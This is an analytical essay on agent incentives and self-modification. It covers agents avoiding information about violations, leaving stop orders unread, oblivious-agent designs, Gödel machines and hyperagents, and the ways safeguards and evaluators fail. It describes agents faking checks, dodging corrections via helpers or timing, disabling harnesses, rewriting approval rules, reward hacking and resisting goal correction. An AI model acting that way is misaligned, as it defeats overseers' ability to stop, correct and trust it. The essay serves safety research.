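Rules for AI agents often give them a reason to avoid information. For example, a rule such as "never knowingly send private data outside the company" gives an agent a reason not to check what a file contains, because finding private data could stop it from finishing its job. Training can create the same incentive without any such rule. If a grader penalises a model for noting a possible violation and going ahead, but gives full marks when the model does the same thing without comment, the model can raise its score either by not looking or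 by looking and not writing down what it saw. The transcript may look the same in both cases.

Developers could make checking worthwhile by punishing unknowing violations too, though perhaps less severely than knowing ones. In the example, the penalty for an unknowing violation has to exceed 10, the reward for the action. It has to be larger if checking takes effort, especially when violations are rare. If checking reduces the agent's reward by 1 and violations happen 1 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 110. For rare harms, it may be more practical to penalise the agent for skipping the check, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the original example, any such penalty above 3 would be enough.

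If an agent is penalized for skipping checks, somebody has to decide which checks are worth making, or the agent will check everything. The agent can also avoid the penalty by only appearing to check. For example, it could search for private data in the one folder where it expects to find none, and then truthfully report that it had looked.

An agent that cares about the harm itself needs less policing. Suppose it weighs other people's losses at a fraction *w* of its own. Acting without checking is then worth 10 − 6*w* to the agent, even if the developer punishes only knowing violations, so it will check whenever *w* is above one half. It would look for the harm even where it could use its instructions as an excuse not to.

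Some evidence suggests that AI agents will avoid knowledge they expect to count against them. METR found that in the July 2026 incident, some agents warned newcomers away from an answer they thought would disqualify them, although METR understands that the check they feared did not exist. This behaviour fits the top row of the table, and it suggests that believing in a penalty for knowing something can be enough to make an agent avoid it. But these agents had already set out to cheat, so we can learn little from the incident about how often agents doing ordinary work avoid inconvenient facts.

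A controlled experiment could test whether agents skip checks to avoid learning about violations. Researchers would give agents the same tasks and the same check that takes almost no effort, and vary only whether the rule covered all violations or only knowing ones. An agent that skips checks because it is careless or running at a low effort setting should skip about as many under both rules. An agent that checks less often when only knowing violations count is probably responding to the incentive to stay ignorant.

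### Unread corrections

An instruction to stop creates the same problem if an agent only has to obey it after reading it. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 to the agent, and there is a 30 percent chance that an unread message tells it to stop. Reading the message first is worth 7 on average, because the agent will have to abandon the job 30 percent of the time. Finishing the job first is worth 10. The agent could do this without disobeying anyone, by starting a long step before the next scheduled check for messages or by passing the work to a helper that doesn't receive them.

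If a rule applies only to instructions the agent has read, the agent has the most reason to avoid reading a message when it strongly suspects that the message says stop. If it is 90 percent sure, reading the message is worth only 1, so the agent gains 9 by leaving it unread. An agent could also pick up the habit of leaving messages unread without any such calculation, if it scored better in training when it finished its work before turning to new messages.

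Developers can remove the advantage of leaving a stop order unread by penalizing the agent for finishing the job after the order is sent, whether or not the agent has read it. With a penalty of 20, leaving the order unread is worth 4 and reading it is worth 7. Developers could also treat a strong suspicion as knowledge, but they would then have to judge what the agent suspected.

An agent can also protect its goal by keeping people ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot might predict that its designer is about to rewrite its reward, and might withhold information to influence the change because it still acts on the old reward. An agent that avoids reading corrections has the same motive as one that hides the reasons for them, so a developer who prevents one behavior should watch for the other.

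### Ignorance by design

Sometimes a designer wants an agent not to know something. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, discusses hiring rules that keep an applicant's sex out of the decision, which seem to conflict with the idea that one should use all one's evidence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a similar practice in machine learning, where hiding which setting a system's training examples came from can help it perform better in a new setting.

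Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, takes the idea much further with what he calls oblivious agents. Part of such an agent's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it, is hidden from the agent. Its total score is the hidden score minus a penalty for knowing what the hidden part is. Three constraints keep it ignorant:

1. The agent can submit a possible outcome to the hidden function and get back a score, but it can't examine or change the function.
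2. Once it has chosen an action, it forgets the score.
3. It can't delete anything else from its memory, so the penalty for any knowledge it gains is permanent.

When people tell the agent what it did wrong, they reveal something about the hidden function, and the agent loses points. It can avoid being corrected by working out what its designers want and doing that. Garcia argues that this incentive exists whatever the hidden function is, even if it is unrelated to the designers' wishes, and that it works better as agents become more intelligent.

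Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling targets without finishing the race. Suppose that circling is worth 10 to an oblivious agent and finishing is worth 4. If circling always brings a correction, and the knowledge in the correction subtracts 20, then circling is worth −10 and the agent will finish the race.

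The agent might also try to circle undetected. With the same numbers, this is worth more than finishing if the agent is over 70 percent confident that it won't be caught. A penalty of 600 would raise that threshold to 99 percent. Garcia argues that a large enough penalty will always deter the agent unless it is completely certain that its deception will succeed, and he considers such certainty very unlikely in the real world.

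But the designers have to set the penalty before they know how confident the agent will become. An overconfident agent will deceive them even if its chances are poor, and a more capable agent may have good grounds for more confidence. This weakens the claim that intelligence makes the design safer. Correction also hurts the agent because it is informative, so an oblivious agent would have a reason to leave its messages unread even if nobody told it to stop. Garcia again answers with a large enough penalty, which has the same problem.

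Keeping the agent ignorant may be hard as well. If a correction reveals something about the hidden function, the absence of a correction also reveals at least a little. The agent also has to avoid drawing conclusions from its own past choices, which it remembers even though it forgets their scores. As with Yudkowsky's basement, it may need to know roughly what the forbidden conclusion is to avoid reaching it.

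Garcia acknowledges several other weaknesses. An oblivious agent might try to change what its designers want, since that would also prevent corrections. The agent also needs a good model of people, so it would probably behave badly until it became capable enough to have one. Nobody has tested the design, and it isn't clear that anyone could build it with a language model, because a network that both holds the goals and does the reasoning has no obvious place for a sealed function.

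Ahmed and Salow argue that a rational agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent need not learn the answer to do this, but the principle doesn't require it to stay ignorant either. For example, a gambler could program a computer to place a bet only if a coin is made of a certain metal, without ever finding out what the coin is made of.

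A harness can do this for an AI agent by cancelling any action that would break a rule, or by ending a run as soon as somebody sends a stop order, without the model reading anything. The agent then gains nothing by not looking. But in the blame example, automatic cancellation leaves it with an expected 7 instead of 10, so an agent that cares only about its own result would be better off if it could switch the harness off.

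## Where does controlling one's thinking become self-modification?

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own code, weights, memory or decision procedure. Some agents already make small changes of this kind when they save notes for later runs, and a few research systems rewrite much of their own harness. An agent that switched off part of its harness would also be changing the system that runs it, which goes further than choosing its next thought. There are several steps between choosing a thought and changing a goal, and it isn't obvious which of them should count as self-modification.

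### From a single thought to a new goal

Suppose a programming agent maintains a shop's website and starts a fresh run for each request. During one run, it decides to read the payment code before the page layout. This decision changes only what the model writes next, and its direct influence ends with the run. Anyone who can read the model's reasoning can see the decision, though companies often hide the raw reasoning from customers.

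The agent then sets itself a budget of 20 attempts to fix a bug. The budget governs many later choices instead of one, but it also ends with the run. The harness can record and enforce it.

Before finishing a run, the agent writes a note that the payment tests are slow and usually pass. Every later run loads the note before starting work. The model and the code are unchanged, but later runs may skip the tests. The note lasts until somebody deletes it. The owner can easily read the note, but may find it hard to tell how much it influences a run that never mentions it.

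Next, the agent saves a script that edits and publishes a page, so that later runs don't have to work out the steps again. Programmers can read and test the script, and it lasts as long as they keep it. If writing it takes 5,000 tokens and each use saves 400, then by the thirteenth use it has saved more tokens than it took to write. An agent that considered only the current request would never write the script, but one that also considered later requests might. In this respect, saving a script is an ordinary decision about how to use computation, made over a longer period.

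The agent could also edit its harness, for instance by rewriting its standing instructions or the rule for when to stop. Such an edit affects every later run, including runs on unrelated tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, notes that people can inspect a harness from outside and edit it, and that the agent can too. The survey orders an agent's changes to itself by how long they last. Revised answers disappear at the end of a task, some weight updates last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

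If the agent generates training data for itself and starts a training run, it changes its own weights. This can alter what it notices and how long it thinks, for as long as anyone uses the new weights. The owner can store the old and new weights and compare them number by number, but must test the model's behaviour to find out what it has learned.

Finally, the agent could change its goal or the rule that approves its changes. Suppose the rule accepts an edit only if the website still passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the rule to accept any edit that raises sales. People may be able to see this change in a single line of code. But the agent's system will check every later edit against the new rule, so its records will show a series of improvements even if the site is getting worse.

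### Is there a real boundary?

Persistence is the most natural criterion for self-modification, though it gives some odd results when used alone. It matters because a bad decision within a run spoils one request, whereas a bad note can spoil the next 500. But a note that the shop's logo is blue may last for years and hardly matter, while a weight update that lasts for one session could change everything the agent does during it.

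Everitt, Filan and colleagues give a stricter definition in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Like Russell and Subramanian, they treat an agent as a function from past events to its next action, and they call this function its policy. A program can learn from experience without changing its policy, because the policy already determines how it will respond to each experience. By this definition, the program modifies itself only when it replaces its policy.

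The definition is clear, but applying it requires deciding what belongs to the agent. Editing the harness is self-modification if the harness is part of the agent, but an ordinary action if the agent is only the model and the harness is part of its environment. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) points out that self-modification may have no exact definition for an agent that is part of its environment. It also notes that such an agent can change itself indirectly, for example by influencing its operator.

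A change could also count as self-modification if it affects the agent's future goals. An agent that becomes faster but keeps its goal seems more like its old self than an equally fast one with a different goal. But Everitt and colleagues show that any policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has changed its goal or only its methods. The website agent's note about slow tests doesn't change its stated goal, yet in later runs the agent may act as if reliable payments mattered less.

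An agent crosses a third boundary when it escapes the original metalevel, the process that people designed to control its work and its changes. The controller in Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent chooses its workers' tasks, but only within a cycle of stages that people designed. Chen and colleagues draw a similar main division between "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves itself against a fixed outside evaluator, and "open-ended recursive self-improvement", in which it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the work they survey is of the first kind.

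An agent can weaken this boundary without editing the evaluator, by learning what the evaluator rewards and producing it. The boundary disappears in a design where one test governs every change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any of its own code, as long as each rewrite passes the same test. One of the simplest rewrites alters how the program divides its time between looking for improvements and acting, which is plain metareasoning. One of the most drastic alters its utility function.

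Controlling one's thinking therefore seems to become self-modification gradually, with no point where the mechanism changes in kind. For safety, though, the most important point is when an agent becomes able to alter the check on its own changes. Until then, people can catch a bad change with a test the agent didn't write.

### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with a program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, which describe its hardware, its starting code, its environment as far as anyone knows it, and its utility function. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

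$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at time } t)\;>\;u(\text{keep running the present code at time } t)$$

Utility *u* accounts for the time the machine spends computing, including time spent on proofs. The time *t* is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time.

The machine might find a better rewrite later if it keeps running its present code, so the inequality also determines when it should stop searching. Suppose it earns 1 per step and has found a rewrite that would earn 1.5 per step but delete the proof searcher. Searching for another 200 steps would give it an even chance of finding a rewrite that earns 2 per step, and if it found none, it would use the first one. With 1,000 steps left, switching now is worth 1,500. Searching first is worth 200 plus 800 steps at an average of 1.75, or 1,600, so the machine should keep searching. With 300 steps left,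 switching is worth 450 and searching first is worth 375, so it should switch.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes this test is "globally optimal", meaning that making it is worth more than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find. The proof requires a formally specified utility function and consistent axioms. Anyone relying on the machine would also need the axioms to be true, because the machine could validly prove from a false description of the world that a harmful rewrite was useful.

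The machine also has to pass up any improvement it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time on many provable ones. The proof also doesn't protect anything that the utility function leaves out. Schmidhuber notes that if the machine could get the most utility by repeating one action as fast as possible, it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

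### Would an agent keep its goals?

A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) drops the proof requirement and shows that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value will not choose to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues ask what must be true of an agent for this to hold.

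In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that assigns the maximum value to every situation. Ten games remain, and a win is worth 1. The agent would win six games if it left its utility function alone, but none if it made the change, because it would then have no reason to play well. Whether it makes the change depends on how it values the future.

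| Type of agent | How it values the future | Leave the function alone | Change the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for how the change will affect its play | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change and the realistic one does not. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might make the change by accident. Language-model agents may be prone to a small version of this mistake if they save notes without considering how later runs will interpret them.

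Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent chooses optimally at the start, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. Adopting a worse policy would itself be a suboptimal action, so an optimal agent won't do it. The result assumes that the agent foresees how its modifications will affect its behaviour, judges them by its current utility function, and never makes a suboptimal choice.

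An agent that keeps its goals is safe only if the goals are right. If its designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also modify itself to stop learning or exploring if it expects either to lower its results as measured by its current utility function. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the chess agent will keep its utility function but tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins.

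### How small errors can grow

Tětek and colleagues examine an agent that optimizes imperfectly. At the start, its choices are worth at most ε less than the best possible ones. The agent also discounts the future, so that each step counts for γ times as much as the step before, with γ below 1. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, then by step *t* a self-modifying agent may be losing as much future value as

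$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

To see why, suppose that a modification will cause a loss of δ from step *t* onwards. Discounted to the first step, this loss is only γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ. An agent whose choices need only be within ε of the best can accept the modification if that is at most ε, so it can accept a larger loss the later the loss begins. The second term is the most that the agent could lose.

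If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the most the agent can lose is 100. The permitted loss grows from 0.27 after 100 steps to about 2 after 300 and 15 after 500. It reaches 100 after about 690 steps, so by then the agent's behaviour could be as bad as possible, even though its first choice was within 0.1 of the best.

Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. An agent that optimizes perfectly for slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function has no reason to adopt a policy that looks worse to it, so its mistakes stay about the same size. They can still be serious. With γ at 0.99, the agent could lose up to 18 of the 100 if its predictions are off by a tenth of a percentage point at every step.

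This is a worst-case result for an agent that can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects. It is alarming only if people discount the distant future less than the agent does. The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves also assumes that those agents' errors stay below ε in every situation they meet. So the theorem removes one reason for confidence in self-modifying agents, since good choices at the start don't guarantee good choices later, but it doesn't predict that these agents will deteriorate.

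Limited thinking produces errors that can grow. An agent that stops deliberating when more thought isn't worth the tokens will sometimes choose an action slightly worse than the best. That is sensible for a single task, but if the agent makes a slightly worse choice about how to modify itself, that choice can affect thousands of later ones. Tětek and colleagues add that knowing it makes such errors may not help the agent much, because its reasoning about them is subject to the same errors.

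### Replacing proofs with tests

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because proving that a change will help is out of reach for realistic systems. A new search tool, for example, might help one language model and confuse another. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built for programming tasks, tests each change instead. It begins with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

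1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent reads the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps any agent that can still edit code.

After 80 rounds of edits by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve changing existing software. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. A smaller gain on the full set is expected, because the search picked the best of many agents by their scores on those 50 tasks. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet,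 with which the original agent scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5 percent.

Some of the new features were better tools for editing files. Others improved the agent's metareasoning by changing how it used its computation. The agent modified itself to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and have another model choose the best result.

Zhang and colleagues kept the model's weights and the rules for running the archive fixed. They also used a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to turn test records into a proposal. They assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible when both tasks consist of editing code, but not when the agent's job is, say, reviewing scientific papers.

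### Editing the procedure for improvement

To remove that assumption, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents in one editable program. A task agent performs the task, and a meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can see earlier versions, their results and the number of rounds left.

The researchers ran this system for 100 rounds on two jobs: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and designing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They repeated each experiment five times. The table shows median scores on tasks held back for testing.

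| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers adapted to each job | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The scores of zero for paper review exaggerate the improvement, because the starting agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format. The full hyperagent clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent. Its lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that an editable improvement procedure did about as well as one that people had adapted to the job.

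The system also developed lasting memory and ways to track its own performance. The improved meta agents could still produce better task agents for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, while the original meta agent could produce almost none.

Even here, people controlled much of the process. The model's weights and the evaluation stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the method of choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed too. Zhang and colleagues have begun to make that method editable as well. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

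Other systems modify themselves as they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools during a software task. An agent like this can choose its next step and edit its harness in the same run. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with Gödel Agent as designs in which the procedure for self-modification is itself editable.

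### Should the agent direct its own learning?

Developers may want to go further. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that lasting self-improvement requires agents to control their own metacognition, which means judging their own abilities, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating the results. In most current systems, people design a fixed loop that does this for the agent. Liu and van der Schaar expect such loops to fail when the agent meets a new kind of task or outgrows the loop. For example, an agent may become better at producing solutions than at checking them, so a loop that relies on the agent's checks stops working.

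Liu and van der Schaar compare systems that give the agent different amounts of control over its learning. In STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning, people decide everything about the learning process. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next. It outperformed a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum. But Voyager can't change how it learns, which Liu and van der Schaar think may limit it on harder problems.

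The hyperagent experiments support part of this argument, since the system did much better when it could edit its improvement procedure. But the hand-adapted system did about as well, so people could still adapt the procedure themselves for the tasks in that study. The case for giving agents control is stronger where tasks change faster than people can redesign the procedure.

It would also remove some of the fixed points that people use for oversight. If the agent decides what to learn and how to measure its progress, its measurements are no longer independent evidence that it is improving. Liu and van der Schaar recognise this risk. They propose that people and agents share these functions, and call for oversight methods that develop along with the agent.

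### Proofs of what a change leaves alone

Tests cover only the cases that someone tries. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a return to proofs. The agent would have to prove only that a change preserves some stated property of the system, whereas Schmidhuber's had to prove that the change is useful.

Her design separates the system being modified from a proposer and a gate. The proposer, which could be a language model, submits a change with a proof. The gate is a small program that checks the proof and rejects the change if the proof fails. People need to trust the gate but not the proposer, since a dishonest or confused proposer can't make an invalid proof pass.

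Amin built an example with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The interpreter's rules are data that a program can change. Under the gate's policy, a change may add new behaviour but must not alter the results of existing programs. One change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that "(2 3 4)" means 2 × 3 × 4 and produces 24. The proposer can prove that this changes nothing else, so "(+ 1 2)" still produces 3. The gate refuses another change, which would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that it preserves existing results.

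A program can also change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up. The standards can therefore develop, with some check on each change. But people still have to choose the policy at the highest level and trust the program that checks the proofs.

A proof of this kind can't show that the property is the right one. The policy in Amin's example would refuse many bug fixes, since fixing a bug often means changing an existing result. A looser policy would allow the fixes but might also allow changes that nobody wanted. Someone has to decide what the system should preserve, and the policy won't protect anything they forget to specify.

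Proofs about a harness also leave out the model, which determines most of a language-model agent's behaviour. Suppose the website agent adds a command that publishes a page without running the tests, and proves that every old command works as before. The proof is correct, but the model may start using the new command for every page. To rule this out, someone would have to prove how the model will behave, and nobody knows how to do that for a large network in an open environment. Proofs that an agent could trust about a smarter successor would be harder still.

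### Where safeguards stop working

A safeguard that works well at one point on the continuum can fail at the next.

| Safeguard | What it can control | What it misses at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A token cap | How long the agent thinks in one run | A note can influence many later runs, each with a new cap |
| Reading saved text | Notes | A saved script can behave differently on inputs nobody has tried |
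| Testing each script separately | Saved routines | An edit to the harness can change when scripts run, or turn off the tests |
| Comparing old and new code | Edits to the harness | A comparison of weights shows which numbers changed but not what the model learned |
| Testing behaviour | Changes to weights | A model with a new goal may behave well in tests |
| Approving each change by a fixed rule | Changes to the agent, including its goal | If the agent can edit the rule, the new version may approve what the old one refused |

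The fifth safeguard is already harder to rely on, because Claude Opus 5 could usually tell transcripts of real use from imitations when asked. The sixth can also fail even if nobody edits the rule. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if benchmarks don't measure safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation of agents to the next. Even a perfectly secure evaluator would keep approving the changes as long as the scores rose.

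Developers can do more to protect the evaluator than they did in the website agent example. They can keep the evaluator, the logs and copies of earlier versions where the agent has no permission to write. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in an isolated environment with strict time limits, and its archive recorded the source of every change so people could return to an earlier version. Its designers also suggest giving future systems a part that the agent cannot modify and that can halt the rest.

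These measures work best against changes to code. They are weaker when the agent can influence the people who maintain the protected parts. For instance, the agent might recommend a new benchmark that happens to favor its own changes. A developer who accepts the recommendation has changed the rule for the agent, and the archive will show no unauthorized edit.

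## Can we predict an agent that directs its own reasoning?

Anyone who approves a change to an agent, or leaves one running overnight, has to predict what it will do. This is harder when the agent decides what to think about, because its next action depends on computations it hasn't chosen yet. But chess programs illustrate why some facts about such an agent are much easier to predict than others.

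### Unknown moves, expected wins

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its engineers could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing those moves. Yet they had good reason to expect strong play, because they knew how the program searched possible continuations and that it picked the moves it rated most likely to win.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how we can be unable to predict a better reasoner's exact choices but still predict something about their results. For example, as a chess program improves, people become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

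Uncertainty about what a skilled agent will do is different from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves before every turn. Arbital describes a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If 5 percent of your probability on each turn goes to moves that are in fact blunders, RandomBlue has only a 13 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without one. A move you thought unlikely is probably a mistake if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something.

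A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, and a second computer could do it in reasonable time. But the engineers gave up the ability to predict the moves without running the program. Developers can run copies of an AI agent too, but a copy uses as much computation as the original, and it will diverge from the original if it sees a different web page or gets different random numbers.

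Vingean uncertainty disappears when a task is so simple that people already know the best play. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can predict that a perfect opponent will block a line of two. Instrumental convergence also sometimes lets people predict an agent's methods without knowing its goal.

### Four things to forecast

A forecaster might want to predict an agent's exact next action, how often it takes each kind of action over many runs, what result it reaches, or how much time and money it spends. Letting the agent control its own computation affects each of these differently.

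An agent's exact actions become harder to predict when it directs its own reasoning. A programming agent's next edit depends on which file it chose to read, what it found there and when it decided it had read enough, and a small change in any of these can change the edit. Reading the agent's reasoning should help, because a written plan narrows down what comes next. But models don't always follow their plans. Claude Opus 5, for example, planned to include a warning in its expense audit, then left it out. Researchers could measure how much the reasoning helps by asking people to predict an agent's next action with and without seeing its reasoning.

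Developers can estimate how often an agent does something by running it many times and counting. They don't need to understand how it thinks, but they can easily miss rare actions. If an agent wrongly deletes a file in 2 percent of runs, there is a 55 percent chance that it won't do so in any of 30 test runs. If an action happens once in a thousand runs, developers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The counts may also not match real use if the agent gets longer tasks there and thinks for longer, or if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

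When an agent controls its own computation, its result can be easier to predict, but the resources it uses can be harder to predict. In the stopping-time model's starting case, an agent's chance of having the right answer after *t* tokens was 1 − exp(−*t*/1,000). The table compares an agent that always uses 2,300 tokens with one that can check its answer and stops as soon as the answer is right.

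| | Always uses 2,300 tokens | Stops when its answer passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Average tokens | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| Tokens in the longest 5% of runs | 2,300 | more than 3,000 |
| Tokens in the longest 1% of runs | 2,300 | more than 4,600 |

The owner of the self-stopping agent can be almost certain of getting a right answer, but has little idea whether it will take 50 tokens or 3,000. A cap on tokens would limit the bill, but the owner would again be unsure whether the answer was right.

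Total use over many tasks is easier to forecast than use on one. Over 100 separate tasks like this, the self-stopping agent would use about 100,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of only 10,000. This forecast assumes that the owner knows how hard the tasks are on average. If they are 50 percent harder than the owner thinks, the bill will be about 50 percent higher than expected, no matter how many tasks there are. Models gave poor estimates in Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's tests, so asking the agent for one may not help much unless developers have trained it to make them, as Zhao and colleagues did.

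### Trusting a reasoner without simulating it

Agents face the same forecasting problem when they build a successor, and even when they decide whether to keep thinking. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. The player can't know what it will think in that minute without doing the thinking. It can still believe something general about those thoughts, such as that they will be aimed at winning. If it expected them to be aimed at losing, it would move at once. Any estimate of the value of computation (VOC) therefore depends on the agent trusting its later reasoning to some extent.

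In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so a less intelligent agent has to reason about its successor in abstract terms. The usual theory of expected utility offers little help with this. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, Bayesian decision theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so the agent would have nothing to learn from more thought.

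A general statement can cover all of a successor's actions without naming any of them. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use statements such as this:

$$\forall o:\quad EU(o,\pi(o))\;\ge\;EU(o,\pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(o))$$

Here *o* is something the successor might observe, *π(o)* is what it would then do, and *π*<sub>fb</sub>*(o)* is a safe default action. *EU* is expected utility, or how good an action's result is on average. The statement means that whatever the successor observes, its action will have at least as much expected utility as the default. Because *π(o)* appears only inside a claim about all possible observations, the agent can believe the claim without working out any particular action.

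One design would let people rely on an agent without predicting its suggestions. A clever but untrusted component suggests an action, with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default, which might be to do nothing. A simple component checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default. People can rely on this agent provided that everything it can prove is true.

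### Where self-trust fails

Now suppose the agent wants to hand over to a successor with the same design. It reasons that the successor will either take the default or find a proof that some other action is at least as good. To conclude that the successor will do at least as well as the default, the agent must also establish that whatever the successor proves is true.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, blocks this step if the successor uses the same system of proof. If a system of the usual kind can prove that a given statement is true if provable, then by the theorem it can prove the statement itself. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. It could also prove that the default is the worst possible action, so an agent using it would accept any suggestion. Without the step, the agent can't justify even an obviously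 harmless change that leaves its successor reasoning exactly as it does. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares also use an example without formal logic to show how too much self-trust can go wrong. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting seems fine. Its later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. A penalty for each delay would solve this case, because pressing the button now would then be better than pressing it later.

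One partial solution gives each version of the agent a slightly weaker proof system than the version before. An agent that starts at level seven can trust a successor at level six, but it runs out of weaker systems after seven rewrites. A more promising solution allows unlimited rewrites, as long as the agent needs to trust only statements about what happens up to any given time, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions a simpler option, which is to let the second agent prove theorems but never act. For self-modification, this could mean limiting which parts of its code the agent may rewrite.

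*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistics. This seems right for the weather or the behaviour of customers, but the objection is weaker when an agent wants to know what its successor's code will do, since logic is well suited to reasoning about code. Still, Fallenstein and Soares don't expect real agents to act entirely on proofs, and today's language-model agents don't. An agent that leaves notes for its later runs relies on those runs without proving anything about them. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, but the agent has no guarantee that the later runs will use the notes well.

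### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some researchers argue that predicting advanced AI is impossible in principle. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof for superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict such a system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

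The proof is about predicting exact decisions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical forecasts and predict a system's overall behaviour. But his conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible does not follow. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, yet its programmers can make sure every move is legal. Safety may likewise require only that an agent never does certain things, though those things are far harder to define and check for in the real world.

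*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its argument on a theorem of Alan Turing's. He proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would harm people. You could then take any program and add an instruction at the end to do harm. The new program does harm only if the original part stops, so the checker's answer would tell you whether it stops. The checker would do what Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

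This argument is valid, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that it applies only to arbitrary programs. People may still be able to predict a particular program. For example, anybody can see that a program that prints one word and stops is harmless, even if it is written in a language that could express every program in Turing's proof.

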